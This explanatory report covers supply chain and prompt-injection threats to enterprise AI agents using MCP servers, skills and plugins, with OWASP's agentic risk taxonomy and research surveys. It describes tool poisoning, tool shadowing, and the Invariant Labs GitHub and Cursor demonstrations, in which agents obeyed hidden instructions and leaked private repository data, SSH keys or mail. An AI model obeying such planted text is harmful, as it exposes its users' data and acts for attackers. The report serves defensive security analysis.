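# Security threats to enterprise AI agents from third-party tools and supply chains

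## How company agents come to depend on outside tools

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that sends mail or queries a database. Companies rarely write all of these tools themselves. They connect their agents to components that other people write, host and update. An agent's agentic supply chain is the full set of these components, including those it loads while running. Whoever controls one of them gains some influence over an agent that can read the company's files and act in the company's name. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a separate entry for this problem in its list for agents.

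In an invented example, a company's finance department runs an invoice agent, which reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in the books. The agent has tools for company mail and the accounts database, and a document converter that turns scanned PDFs into text. The company's developers wrote the database tool, and the mail provider supplies and hosts the mail tool. The converter comes from a small outside firm, which runs it as a service on its own machines and also publishes a version for customers to install.

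### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a supplier mails a scanned invoice and the agent needs a conversion tool to read it. The model cannot ask for the tool without knowing that it exists, so the software around the model first requests a list of available tools. Most of what follows uses the terms of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools. Each entry in an MCP tool list has a name and an input schema, which sets out the parameters the tool accepts. According to the MCP project's page on tools, an entry may also include a plain-language description and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. The software then adds these entries to the model's context, the text the model reads before responding.

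The model then uses the tool metadata, the user's request and the context to select a tool and generate its arguments (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*). The converter's code plays no part in this step, so if the description is wrong about what the code does, the model has very little other information on which to base its choice.

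So far the model has only written the name of the converter and a reference to the file. Ordinary software takes that text, sends the call to the converter and waits for an answer. The natural time for a person to step in is before the software sends the call. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it does not prescribe how to ask. An invoice agent that works through the night's mail may well run unattended.

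Finally, the converter's output goes back into the model's context. The model reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number, and the loop starts again, perhaps with a call to the accounts database.

Outside text entered the context twice during this call, first as the converter's description and then as its result. The result also has more than one outside author, since its words come from whoever wrote the invoice. Because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, it may follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. Such text is called a prompt injection. A clerk would find it odd if the scanned invoice included an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, but a model might follow it.

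Databases once had a similar weakness, and they now have a good remedy for it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a parameterised database query sends the command and the values through separate channels, so the database never treats a value as part of the command. The paper contrasts this with skills, the folders of written instructions that some agents load, which lack such a separation. Tool results have much the same problem once they enter the agent's context.

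Chatbots are also vulnerable to prompt injection, but the consequences are milder. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an injection which makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run code or send data out. It cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has since patched. A specially crafted email could use the flaw to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Attackers can also put the hostile text in a tool's description instead of its results, which is called tool poisoning.

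### Hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, partly to reduce the number of integrations needed to connect applications to tools. Without a common standard, connecting M applications to N tools can take up to M × N separate integrations, as Li and colleagues explain, so ten applications and fifty tools could need 500. If every application and every tool implements the same protocol once, about sixty implementations are enough. MCP is now the de facto standard for such connections, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

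MCP divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the application in which the agent runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program or service that offers tools. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. The invoice agent therefore has one host, three clients and three servers.

The host keeps the full conversation. The Model Context Protocol project's architecture page states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another. Under this design, the converter gets the scanned invoice but not the surrounding mail thread. This protection depends on the host, and the NSA warns that a client may share information freely enough for several servers to see it. The protection also limits only what the servers receive, but the descriptions and results that all three servers return end up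 together in a single context.

A server can be local or remote. A local server runs on the company's own machine, often with the same access to files as the person who started it. Security staff can inspect its code, which stays the same until somebody updates it. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and cannot read the company's disk, but the company sees only requests and responses, and the operator can replace the code at any time.

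Somebody usually adds a server by putting a few lines in a configuration file. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of MCP projects, describes how the host reads this file at run time and connects to each server it names. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 85.2% configured their servers through files, with no common convention for naming those files. A security team that wants an inventory of the servers in use therefore has no single filename to search for.

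Most useful servers also require credentials. An API key is a secret string that identifies a program, and an access token is a credential that a service issues after a user signs in and approves access. The invoice agent needs a credential for the mailbox, another for the database and probably a third for its account with the converter firm. Practice lags behind the standards. According to the November 2026 roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026), existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens, and the NSA notes that authorization in MCP is optional. Each credential's permissions determine what the agent can access with it.

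The Model Context Protocol is still changing. Its versioning page gives 2026-07-28 as the current revision, and its roadmap sets the next for 30 March 2027. The July revision made every request self-contained, so a client no longer opens a session with a server before calling its tools. More importantly, the protocol still allows a server to change the tools it offers over time, so a tool list that a company approved in August may no longer match what the server offers.

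### Marketplaces, plugins and skills

People find most of these components in marketplaces, public registries from which they install MCP servers, skills, plugins or extensions. Companies run some of these marketplaces and independent enthusiasts run others. Tang and colleagues collected 368,754 usable listings from 17 such sites. Merging duplicates left 124,267 separate projects, so the average project appears about three times and a count of listings overstates the supply by that factor. Tounoussi and colleagues searched a different mix of directories, package registries and code and found 78,302 candidate servers, but they have not yet measured how many are actually servers.

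Choosing among similar tools is hard. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that all send a message through Gmail. Their projects had between 0 and 1,015 stars, GitHub's measure of approval, and had last been updated between 15 and 480 days earlier. The tools came from both organisations and individuals. A company that wants its agent to send email has to pick one, and the marketplaces' broad categories do little to help it compare them.

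Evidence of how much these tools are used is weaker than evidence of how many are available. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July revision reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the project's main development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the number at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Both publishers have a stake in the protocol's success, but the larger problem is that downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated build can fetch the same library many times a day, while a company that connects to a remote server may download nothing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 19,388 MCP servers, could match only 3,854 of them to download data and treats the results as a sign of interest among developers.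 The growth is hard to doubt, but these figures don't show how many companies run agents on third-party servers every day.

In 2023, before MCP existed, OpenAI let outside developers extend ChatGPT with plugins. Each plugin declared a fixed set of operations and ran on its developer's servers, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before publication. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI ended the program in April 2024. "Plugin" is now a loose name for add-ons to particular agent products. Li and colleagues report that neither MCP nor the major skill marketplaces require a review before publication, as OpenAI did.

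Skills are the newest of these formats. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a short description and then instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Much of the appeal is that people can write a skill without programming. Someone in the finance department, for example, could write one that explains how the company books travel expenses.

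An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the model receives only the names and descriptions of all installed skills. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions into the context, and it opens supplementary files only if the instructions refer to them. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, so the model acts on the result without seeing the code that produced it. A script's access depends on the product. Li and colleagues observe that the same skill runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. General statements about how dangerous skills are therefore warrant caution.

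### Terms from the ordinary software supply chain

Companies relied on other people's code long before they had agents, and much of the vocabulary carries over. A dependency is a piece of outside software that a program needs in order to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a program that names ten may pull in hundreds. Programmers get them from package registries, and the best known are npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many local MCP servers are installed from the same two registries, which exposes them to the same attacks. In typosquatting, for example, an attacker registers a name that differs from a popular package's by a letter or so and waits for a person or an agent to enter the wrong name.

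Several defences rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash. A company that has reviewed version 2.1 of the converter can record its hash and refuse to install any file that doesn't match, which is called pinning. A digital signature links the file to a publisher by showing that the holder of a particular key signed that exact file. Neither a matching hash nor a signature shows that the file is harmless, and an attacker who steals the key can sign any file. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product and their versions. When a package is reported as compromised, a company can use the list to check quickly whether it is affected.

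All of these need a definite object to work on. The company can hash the converter's installable version because it is a file, but it has nothing comparable to fingerprint when the converter is a remote service.

### Dependencies fixed in advance and dependencies chosen at run time

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of research on attacks against agents, bases its account on the differences between the dependencies of traditional software and those of agents, which it sets out in a table. Developers settle traditional software's dependencies when they build or deploy it. These are libraries and binaries from verified vendors, and attackers look for flaws in the code. An agent settles its dependencies while it runs, drawing tools, documents and data from whatever sources it happens to consult, and attackers manipulate it through the meaning of the text. Conventional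 dependencies also form a graph without loops, whereas an agent's output can return later as its input.

One example is an AI agent that has to book a hotel in Berlin. It searches the web and finds a blog post which says that one hotel gives a corporate discount through a special interface. The agent then downloads and runs a code library that the post recommends. Nobody at the company had heard of the library when they deployed the agent, so they could not have reviewed it beforehand.

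The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplifies both sides. Yang and colleagues write that an instruction to import numpy, a mathematics library, resolves to a specific hash before deployment, but that is true only where developers have pinned the version, and many do not. "Verified vendor" is also too generous a description for registries on which almost anyone can publish. Company agents often have less freedom than the travel agent. Tounoussi and colleagues extracted 9,200 declarations of MCP servers from configuration files in public repositories, each recording a choice somebody made before the agent ran.

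The invoice agent falls in between. Its list of servers is fixed, and yet a good deal of what steers it arrives later and from outside:

| Part | Who can change it | When it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and list of servers | The company | Before deployment |
| Database tool | The company | Before deployment |
| Language model | The model provider | At every step of the loop |
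| Mail tool | The mail provider | At every call |
| Converter's description | The converter firm | Whenever the host fetches the tool list |
| Converter's code | The converter firm and its own suppliers | At every call |
| Text of an invoice | Anyone who can send mail to the address | With every message |

The company could regain some control by installing the converter's downloadable version and pinning it. The code and description would then stay as they were when reviewed, provided the package does not fetch anything else while it runs. Someone would have to review each update, and the invoices would still come from strangers.

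## How OWASP and the surveys classify these threats

On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list of what it regards as the most critical security risks of AI agents. The fourth entry, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". Companies use such entries to label incidents and identify which control should have stopped them, so a wrong label can lead them to the wrong remedy. A team that labels an attack as a supply chain attack will look for a bad component to remove or pin, but one of OWASP's own examples involved no bad component.

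### What ASI04 covers

Cox (2026), in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*, quotes the published definition, which covers agents, tools and related artefacts that come from third parties and may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". The invoice agent's converter would be malicious if its developers had built it to steal invoices, compromised if somebody had broken into an honest firm and altered its code, and tampered with in transit if someone had changed the package on its way from the firm to the company. Cox remarks that practically every agent has third-party components. Whether the definition applies therefore depends almost entirely on the condition of those components.

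OWASP's list of components includes models and their weights, tools, plug-ins, datasets, other agents, registries and update channels. It also names two protocols, MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent), the latter for messages between agents. For the invoice agent, the list covers the language model, the mail tool and the converter, along with npm or PyPI if the company installs anything from them, but it does not clearly cover the invoices.

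OWASP's older list for applications built on language models already had a supply chain entry, LLM03:2025. OWASP says LLM03 focuses on static dependencies, such as a model's weights, while ASI04 covers capabilities that an agent puts together at run time.

The example vulnerabilities are more concrete. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, picks out poisoned prompt templates, tool-descriptor injection, impersonation and compromised MCP servers. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, a security vendor's glossary page, adds compromised registries and poisoned knowledge plugins. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026), an essay that goes through OWASP's scenarios one at a time, fills in how some of them work. Put together, the examples run as follows:

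- An agent fetches a prompt template (a reusable block of instructions) from an outside source, and someone has hidden extra instructions in it.
- An attacker writes instructions into a tool's description or other metadata. This is tool poisoning under another name.
- A malicious service takes a name close to that of a legitimate one, or copies its identity and interface, and the agent connects to it.
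- An attacker takes over an MCP server or a registry. The registry then hands out altered components with manifests that look properly signed, and the software managing the agents accepts them because it trusts the registry.
- A plugin looks up background text for the agent in an outside index, and an attacker gradually fills that index with misleading entries.

An earlier public draft, OWASP's *ASI04*, opened with the loading of tools, prompts and models at run time, whoever supplied them, whereas the published definition opens with third parties. The difference matters for components that a company writes itself but loads at run time. Velida, in *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, describes a health-data agent that fetches its main instructions from a configuration store when it starts. Anyone who could alter that store could change the agent's behaviour without touching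 its code. This case fits the draft's opening well but fits the published definition badly, because the instructions are the developer's own. The published controls do, however, call for putting prompts under version control and pinning them by hash.

The draft also lacked the examples of registries and knowledge plugins. Its fourth example was a poisoned package that uses AI assistants already installed on a programmer's machine to search it for passwords.

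OWASP illustrated the draft with five scenarios. Someone planted a destructive prompt in Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Attackers put a backdoor into Nx, a build tool distributed through npm. A fake package for the email service Postmark secretly copied users' mail to an attacker. A demonstration called AgentSmith used a public collection of prompts to route agents' traffic through a proxy. The fifth scenario, an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server, is the hardest to classify.

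### The boundaries with neighbouring entries

The OWASP draft distinguishes ASI04 from ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, by the condition of the tool before the agent uses it. ASI04 covers tools that someone has already poisoned, impersonated or hijacked. ASI02 covers an agent's harmful use of an uncompromised tool within its actual permissions, such as an invoice agent emailing the whole ledger to a stranger through the company's mail tool.

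ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks that change the agent's goal. If the invoice agent obeys an instruction hidden in a scanned invoice, an outsider has replaced its task, even though every component worked as intended.

ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, is about authority that an agent should not have. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by a co-lead of the OWASP project, gives the example of a programmer's assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a less trusted agent during a handoff, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a repository, though nobody has tampered with either agent. According to Velida, the controls for ASI02 and ASI03 limit what an agent can do and who it can be, while ASI04 concerns whether it is running the code its owners think it is.

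The boundaries between ASI04 and the remaining two categories, ASI05 and ASI07, are less clear. ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, covers agents that generate or run unsafe code, and Resilient Cyber reports that its examples include installing a malicious package. The travel agent that downloaded a library on a blog post's recommendation would therefore fit ASI05 and ASI04 equally well. ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied descriptor so that other agents accept it as legitimate. He also lists agents and their "agent cards", the files that describe what they can do, among the components ASI04 covers, so a fake agent with a copied card belongs under both ASI07 and ASI04.

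Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. The published definition of goal hijack lists "malicious artifacts" and deceptive tool outputs among the attacker's methods, and a poisoned tool can supply either. *Package security problems for AI agents* found package-related scenarios in all ten categories and concluded that they do not fit neatly into any one.

The entries can be read as names for different points along an attack. A poisoned converter enters through the supply chain (ASI04), changes the agent's goal (ASI01) and does its damage through the mail tool (ASI02). A company that records only one of the three will lose information about how the attacker got in or what the agent then did. Giving each incident one label for the entry point and another for the harmful action would preserve both.

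### The GitHub exploit

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is a first-hand account of an attack that Invariant Labs staged. GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs set up a user with one public repository, several private ones and an agent connected to all of them through GitHub's official MCP server. Acting as the attacker, it then posted an issue on the public repository and hid instructions for the agent in the text.

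The attack began when the user made an ordinary request for the agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetched the issues and followed the hidden instructions in them. It read the user's private repositories, then opened a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect, on the public repository. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The agent ran in Claude Desktop on Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

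No component in this chain was malicious, compromised or altered. The genuine server returned the issue exactly as the attacker had written it. Invariant Labs states that the attack works "even with fully trusted tools" and that the server's code contains no flaw, so GitHub cannot fix the problem on its side alone. The firm's claim about the code is more persuasive because it sells security software for agents and headlines the finding as a critical vulnerability in the server. Under OWASP's published definitions, the exploit is a goal hijack followed by tool misuse.

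OWASP nevertheless used the GitHub exploit as the example for ASI04. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cite it in the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as evidence of how easily attackers can poison run-time components. The draft entry probably explains this classification. It describes the exploit as involving a malicious public tool with hidden instructions in its metadata, and cites Invariant Labs' report, which describes no such tool. OWASP may have conflated the exploit with tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs mentions only as a contrast. *Package security problems for AI agents* retells a case in almost the same words as the draft, so the mistake seems to have reached the published list. Sotiropoulos's slides give a third version, in which the attacker crafts metadata or parameters that make the GitHub tool return misleading suggestions.

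A better argument for classifying a GitHub server that fetches strangers' issues under ASI04 is that the category already includes a plugin whose outside index an attacker has filled with misleading entries. The two cases look much the same, since both tools work as designed while strangers supply the text. But by that reasoning, every invoice that reaches the invoice agent is also part of its supply chain, and the goal hijack category would cover very little.

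The choice of category has practical consequences. A company that had pinned GitHub's server, checked its signature and listed it in a software bill of materials would still have leaked the same data. Invariant Labs instead proposes limiting how data flows, for example by allowing an agent to work with only one repository per session.

### Other cases with two labels

In the Amazon Q incident, by contrast, someone had tampered with a component. The draft lists the incident under supply chain because the planted prompt went out in an official Amazon update. The launch post lists it under tool misuse because the prompt was meant to use legitimate tools destructively. Both classifications are defensible, one by cause and the other by intended effect, but someone who reads only the launch post would not learn that the attack arrived through an update.

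OWASP's accounts of the Nx attack differ on what the agents did. In the draft, the malware used AI assistants already on the victim's machine to search for valuable secrets. In the published list, as reported in *Package security problems for AI agents*, coding agents installed the poisoned release automatically, without human review. Stopping other programs from running an installed assistant would address the first version, while restricting what an agent may install would address the second.

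### Sorting by phase and by property

Yang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating data as a supply chain of its own, and they divide attacks on it into transient and persistent ones. Under their scheme, the GitHub exploit is a supply chain attack because it came through the data, even though the tools were sound. OWASP also classifies it as a supply chain attack, although its own definitions don't support that.

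They divide attacks on tools by phase: discovery, when the agent finds and selects a tool; implementation, which covers the tool's code; and invocation, when the agent calls the tool with its arguments and permissions. Discovery differs most from ordinary software because the agent picks whichever tool seems to suit the request, a matching process that Yang and colleagues describe as probabilistic. An attacker can therefore exploit this phase by making a tool seem suitable, without needing a flaw in anyone's code.

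Four properties have to hold if a tool call is to be safe, and the converter shows what each amounts to:

- Identity integrity means that the tool which answers is the one the agent was meant to use. A converter with a lookalike name breaks it.
- Semantic binding means that the description matches what the tool does. A converter that offers to read scans, and also keeps copies of them, breaks it.
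- Authority bounding means that a call carries no more power than the task requires. The converter needs one file, so a call that also hands over the mailbox token breaks it.
- Implementation integrity means that the running code is the code its publisher released or its customer reviewed. Somebody who alters the converter on the firm's servers breaks it.

The properties are useful because they can fail separately. If the converter firm itself writes a dishonest description, signs the package and never changes it, identity and implementation are intact. A signature check would pass, but semantic binding would still have failed. In the GitHub exploit, the server was genuine, correctly described and unaltered, but authority failed because one session could read private repositories and also write to a public one.

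Semantic binding looks like the hardest of the four to check. A hash can show whether a file has changed, but no comparable test exists for whether an English description accurately describes a program.

### Three more schemes

In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that monitors agents for attacks at Uber, where most of the authors work. To test it, they drew up a framework of five tactics and 17 techniques. In security work, a tactic is usually an attacker's goal at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. They based the framework on public reports and Uber's records of agent activity. Those records come from the coding tools Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, so the framework may suit coding agents better than agents that do other work, such as reading invoices.

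The paper also lists three main risks of MCP in a company: leaked data, unauthorised access and disrupted operations. These are consequences of an attack, which makes them a good starting point for monitoring. In an example from Li, Hu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket from Jira, a program for tracking work, and the agent reads the user's login keys and contacts an outside address. A monitoring system can raise the alarm at this point without identifying whether the instruction came from the ticket, a tool description or a compromised server, but the people responsible for preventing a repeat need to know the source.

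Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to lists that sort threats by type of attack. Such lists can put two attacks together that need different defences, and they do not tell a designer where to place a control. The survey sorts by location instead, with seven layers:

- the underlying model,
- its planning,
- its memory,
- the execution of tools,
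- coordination among agents,
- the surrounding ecosystem,
- governance.

A second axis is how an attack unfolds over time: within one model call, within one session, across sessions, or at a deeper level such as the model's training data.

Chu placed 116 papers on this grid of 28 cells, some in more than one cell, making 144 placements. The six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest kinds of attack received nine placements (6.3%), compared with about 31 if the placements had been spread evenly. Chu argues that these neglected cells contain the most severe threats, and found no published defence for slow attacks on the ecosystem layer, where supply chain attacks belong. One person classified all the papers. The search excluded vendors' advisories and most conference talks by practitioners, so empty cells show where academics have published little, and companies may have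 defences that no paper describes.

The time axis also fits supply chains imperfectly. Under Chu's coding rules, a paper counts as dealing with an attack across sessions only if the attack writes to the agent's memory. A rug pull, in which a tool turns malicious after approval, need not do so. If the company approves the converter in August and the firm changes it in October, the attack would still count as single-session on a literal reading, even though that delay is the main problem for a company that approves tools only once.

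OWASP also has a separate list for MCP. The advice in its supply chain entry, *MCP04:2025* ("Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering"), is close to ordinary software practice. OWASP recommends that companies pin versions, avoid direct downloads from the public internet, scan for known flaws, and validate signatures both when a component is installed and when it starts. This advice suits the installable version of the converter much better than the hosted one.

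One hypothetical attack is enough to compare the schemes. Suppose the company has installed the converter on its own machines. An attacker breaks into the converter firm and publishes a new release under the firm's name. The converter's description now contains an instruction for agents to include the supplier's recent mail with every scan, and its code sends that mail to the attacker. The company's update routine installs the release, and the invoice agent follows the instruction.

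| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the failure goes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Type of risk | ASI04 for the release, then ASI01 and ASI02 for the agent's actions |
| OWASP's 2025 LLM list | Type of risk | LLM03 (supply chain) and LLM01 (prompt injection) |
| OWASP's MCP list | Type of risk in MCP systems | MCP04 for the altered release |
| Yang and colleagues | Phase and broken property | Discovery, implementation and invocation; every property fails except identity |
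| Li, Hu and colleagues | Consequence, in their list of main risks | Leaked data |
| Chu | Layer and time | Ecosystem layer, within one session |

Identity integrity is intact because the release came from the firm's account. Yang and colleagues' scheme is the only one in the table that records this. This detail matters because a check on the publisher's name would have let the release through.

Chu's survey includes a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This does not settle where a company should defend against the poisoned release, because that attack spans more than one layer. It enters through the ecosystem and acts through the mail tool, where a monitor has some chance of noticing that an agent asked to convert a scan has started reading old emails.

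### Whether the risk is new

OWASP presents ASI04 as a new kind of risk. It argues in the draft that a traditional supply chain attack changes what code does, while an attack on an agent can change what the agent decides, even if no code is flawed. Agents also load components as they work, so the set of things to protect keeps changing. Cox calls this live supply chain virtually unprecedented in software. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026), which studies the same run-time supply chains as Yang and colleagues, describes a "Viral Agent Loop" in which agents spread hostile text like a worm, without any software vulnerability.

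*Package security problems for AI agents* takes nearly the opposite view and finds older equivalents for many of the scenarios. An attacker who registers a fake agent with a discovery service is doing what squatters do with package names, and an agent card that exaggerates the agent's abilities resembles a package with a false manifest. The essay's main example is OpenClaw, an agent platform with its own system for installing skills and plugins. OpenClaw accumulated 238 CVEs (numbered public records of security flaws) between February and early April 2026. One of these flaws let a malicious skill archive write files outside its intended folder, a mistake that developers of package managers learned to avoid years ago. On this account, the difference with agents is speed. A person at a terminal might notice a strange message during an installation and stop, but an agent installs the package,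 runs it and goes on to the next step, often with broader permissions than the person would have.

The incidents give this side a good deal of support. In March 2026 someone put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach their language models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that the bad version stayed on PyPI for three hours, with nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. Many of the victims were building agents, but the attack used an ordinary poisoned package and would have worked just as well with a photo-editing library.

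Loading components at run time is also older than agents, so "virtually unprecedented" is too strong. For decades, web pages have fetched scripts from other companies' servers when somebody views the page, and page owners have had to worry about what those companies might send.

But the sceptical essay accepts that part of the threat is new, because agents interpret metadata as instructions. A misleading description on npm can deceive a programmer, but the package manager does not read the description and forward someone's email because of it. OWASP, in turn, concedes the importance of classical defences. Its draft separates them from agent-specific measures and tells organisations to put them in place first.

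Of the four properties, identity and implementation integrity are inherited problems, and a company's software security team probably already has the tools for them. Authority is an old problem that agents make worse by holding many credentials at once. Semantic binding is partly new, because a tool's description now steers the program that reads it. A company that treats ASI04 as wholly new risks buying tools that duplicate its existing ones, but nobody will read the tool descriptions if it treats the entry as wholly old.

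### How the lists came about

OWASP's lists rest mainly on expert judgement. According to OWASP, more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on the agentic list, and the launch post cites hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. The review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle, and the chief technology officer of Zenity, an AI security firm. Sotiropoulos names banks, regulators and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies consulted. So many reviewers are unlikely to have missed a well-known danger, but their agreement is weaker evidence of how often each danger occurs, and some of them sell products for these risks.

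The launch post says the risks "are not theoretical". Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a named example for six of the ten entries, but none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. At least two of the six examples, the GitHub exploit and an attack on the early agent Auto-GPT, were demonstrations by security researchers. Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but they give little evidence of how often criminals use it.

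The evidence has improved since. Help Net Security compares two editions of another OWASP publication, the *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. The 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition draws on CVEs, vendors' advisories and breach reports. The article's headline attributes most agent security failures in production to prompt injection, but that finding depends heavily on how incidents are classified. A poisoned tool description could count as prompt injection, a supply chain attack or both, and even OWASP, which wrote the categories, classified the GitHub exploit in a surprising way.

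ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, reports that prompt injection remains first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, while supply chain has dropped from third place to fourth. An entry can drop because another risk has grown or because some of its cases now carry a different label, so the lower ranking does not show that supply chain attacks became rarer.

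## Tool descriptions written to mislead the agent

A tool description is meant to influence the model. The firm that makes the invoice agent's converter writes its description so that the model will call the converter only for scanned invoices. Honest descriptions often contain minor instructions, such as to use a different tool for plain text files. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that MCP treats the description as free text, with no limit on its length or content and no label to separate information from instructions. They read the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that all eleven pass the description to the model unchecked.

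The person who approves a tool usually sees less of its description than the model receives. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which named tool poisoning, reported that many clients do not show users the full description. An administrator might therefore approve a converter based on its name and a one-line summary, while the model receives several more paragraphs.

### A poisoned tool that never runs

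Suppose the converter's description also contains an invented rule that a copy of every payment confirmation must go to an archive address for audit purposes, and the attacker controls that address. The model reads the rule alongside the descriptions of the mail and database tools.

A supplier then sends an invoice as ordinary text, so the agent has no scan to convert and never calls the converter. It enters the amount in the books and starts writing a confirmation to the supplier. A rule in its context seems to apply, so it adds the archive address and calls the company's own mail tool, which works normally. The log shows a trusted tool, a valid credential and an email that the agent was supposed to send. A security team that reviews only calls to the converter will miss this email.

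This is tool shadowing, in which a description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool. The programmer Simon Willison relates such attacks to the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which a program with authority acts for somebody who lacks it. Here, the agent uses its access to the company's mailbox on behalf of the converter firm, which has none.

A hostile description can also make the agent do something nobody requested, such as reading a file of passwords and passing the contents to the converter as an extra parameter. Or it can make the attacker's converter look better than a legitimate one, so that the agent chooses it. This may not require a hidden instruction, since a boastful description can be enough.

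| Effect | What the invoice agent does | Does it have to call the attacker's tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying a hidden instruction | Reads a file that has nothing to do with the invoice and passes it on | Only if that tool is how the data leaves |
| Tool shadowing | Uses the real mail tool, but with an added or changed recipient | No |
| Biased selection | Picks the attacker's converter over an honest one | Yes |
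| Hostile output, for comparison | Follows text inside an invoice or another tool result | No, but some tool has to return the text first |

Hostile tool output differs from all three in when it reaches the agent and often in who wrote it. A tool description enters the context before the agent starts work and is loaded again in every session while the server stays connected. Output arrives after the agent calls a tool, and a stranger may have written it, as in the GitHub exploit.

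Attacks written for tool output can fail when placed in tool descriptions. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took hostile texts that other researchers had written for tool output and moved them into descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning mode on and 0.0% with it off, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% and 14.0% of the time. Their explanation is that a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description is one of many and has to specify when its instruction applies. They made this comparison on only one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that resists hostile output will also resist hostile descriptions.

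### Invariant Labs' demonstration

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs published two experiments with the agent in Cursor. In the first, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a configuration file and a private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines), put both into an extra parameter, and distract the user with an explanation of the arithmetic. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call first, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

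For the second experiment, Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted mail server. The adding tool's description now included the claim that all email had to go to a different address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's mail to the attacker, even though the user had named another recipient. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call.

Neither experiment gives a success rate. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for poisoned descriptions.

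A malicious server running on the user's own machine could often read the keys without the agent's help, so the first experiment would be less worrying in that case. Tool poisoning gives an attacker more when the server is remote or when the agent holds a credential that the server lacks. The second experiment better illustrates the risk to a company, because the mail account belonged to a different server.

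### The MCPTox benchmark

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. With help from language models, they wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool description. They placed the description among the server's genuine tools in the model's context and recorded the tool call the model requested. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to use a genuine tool for the harmful action.

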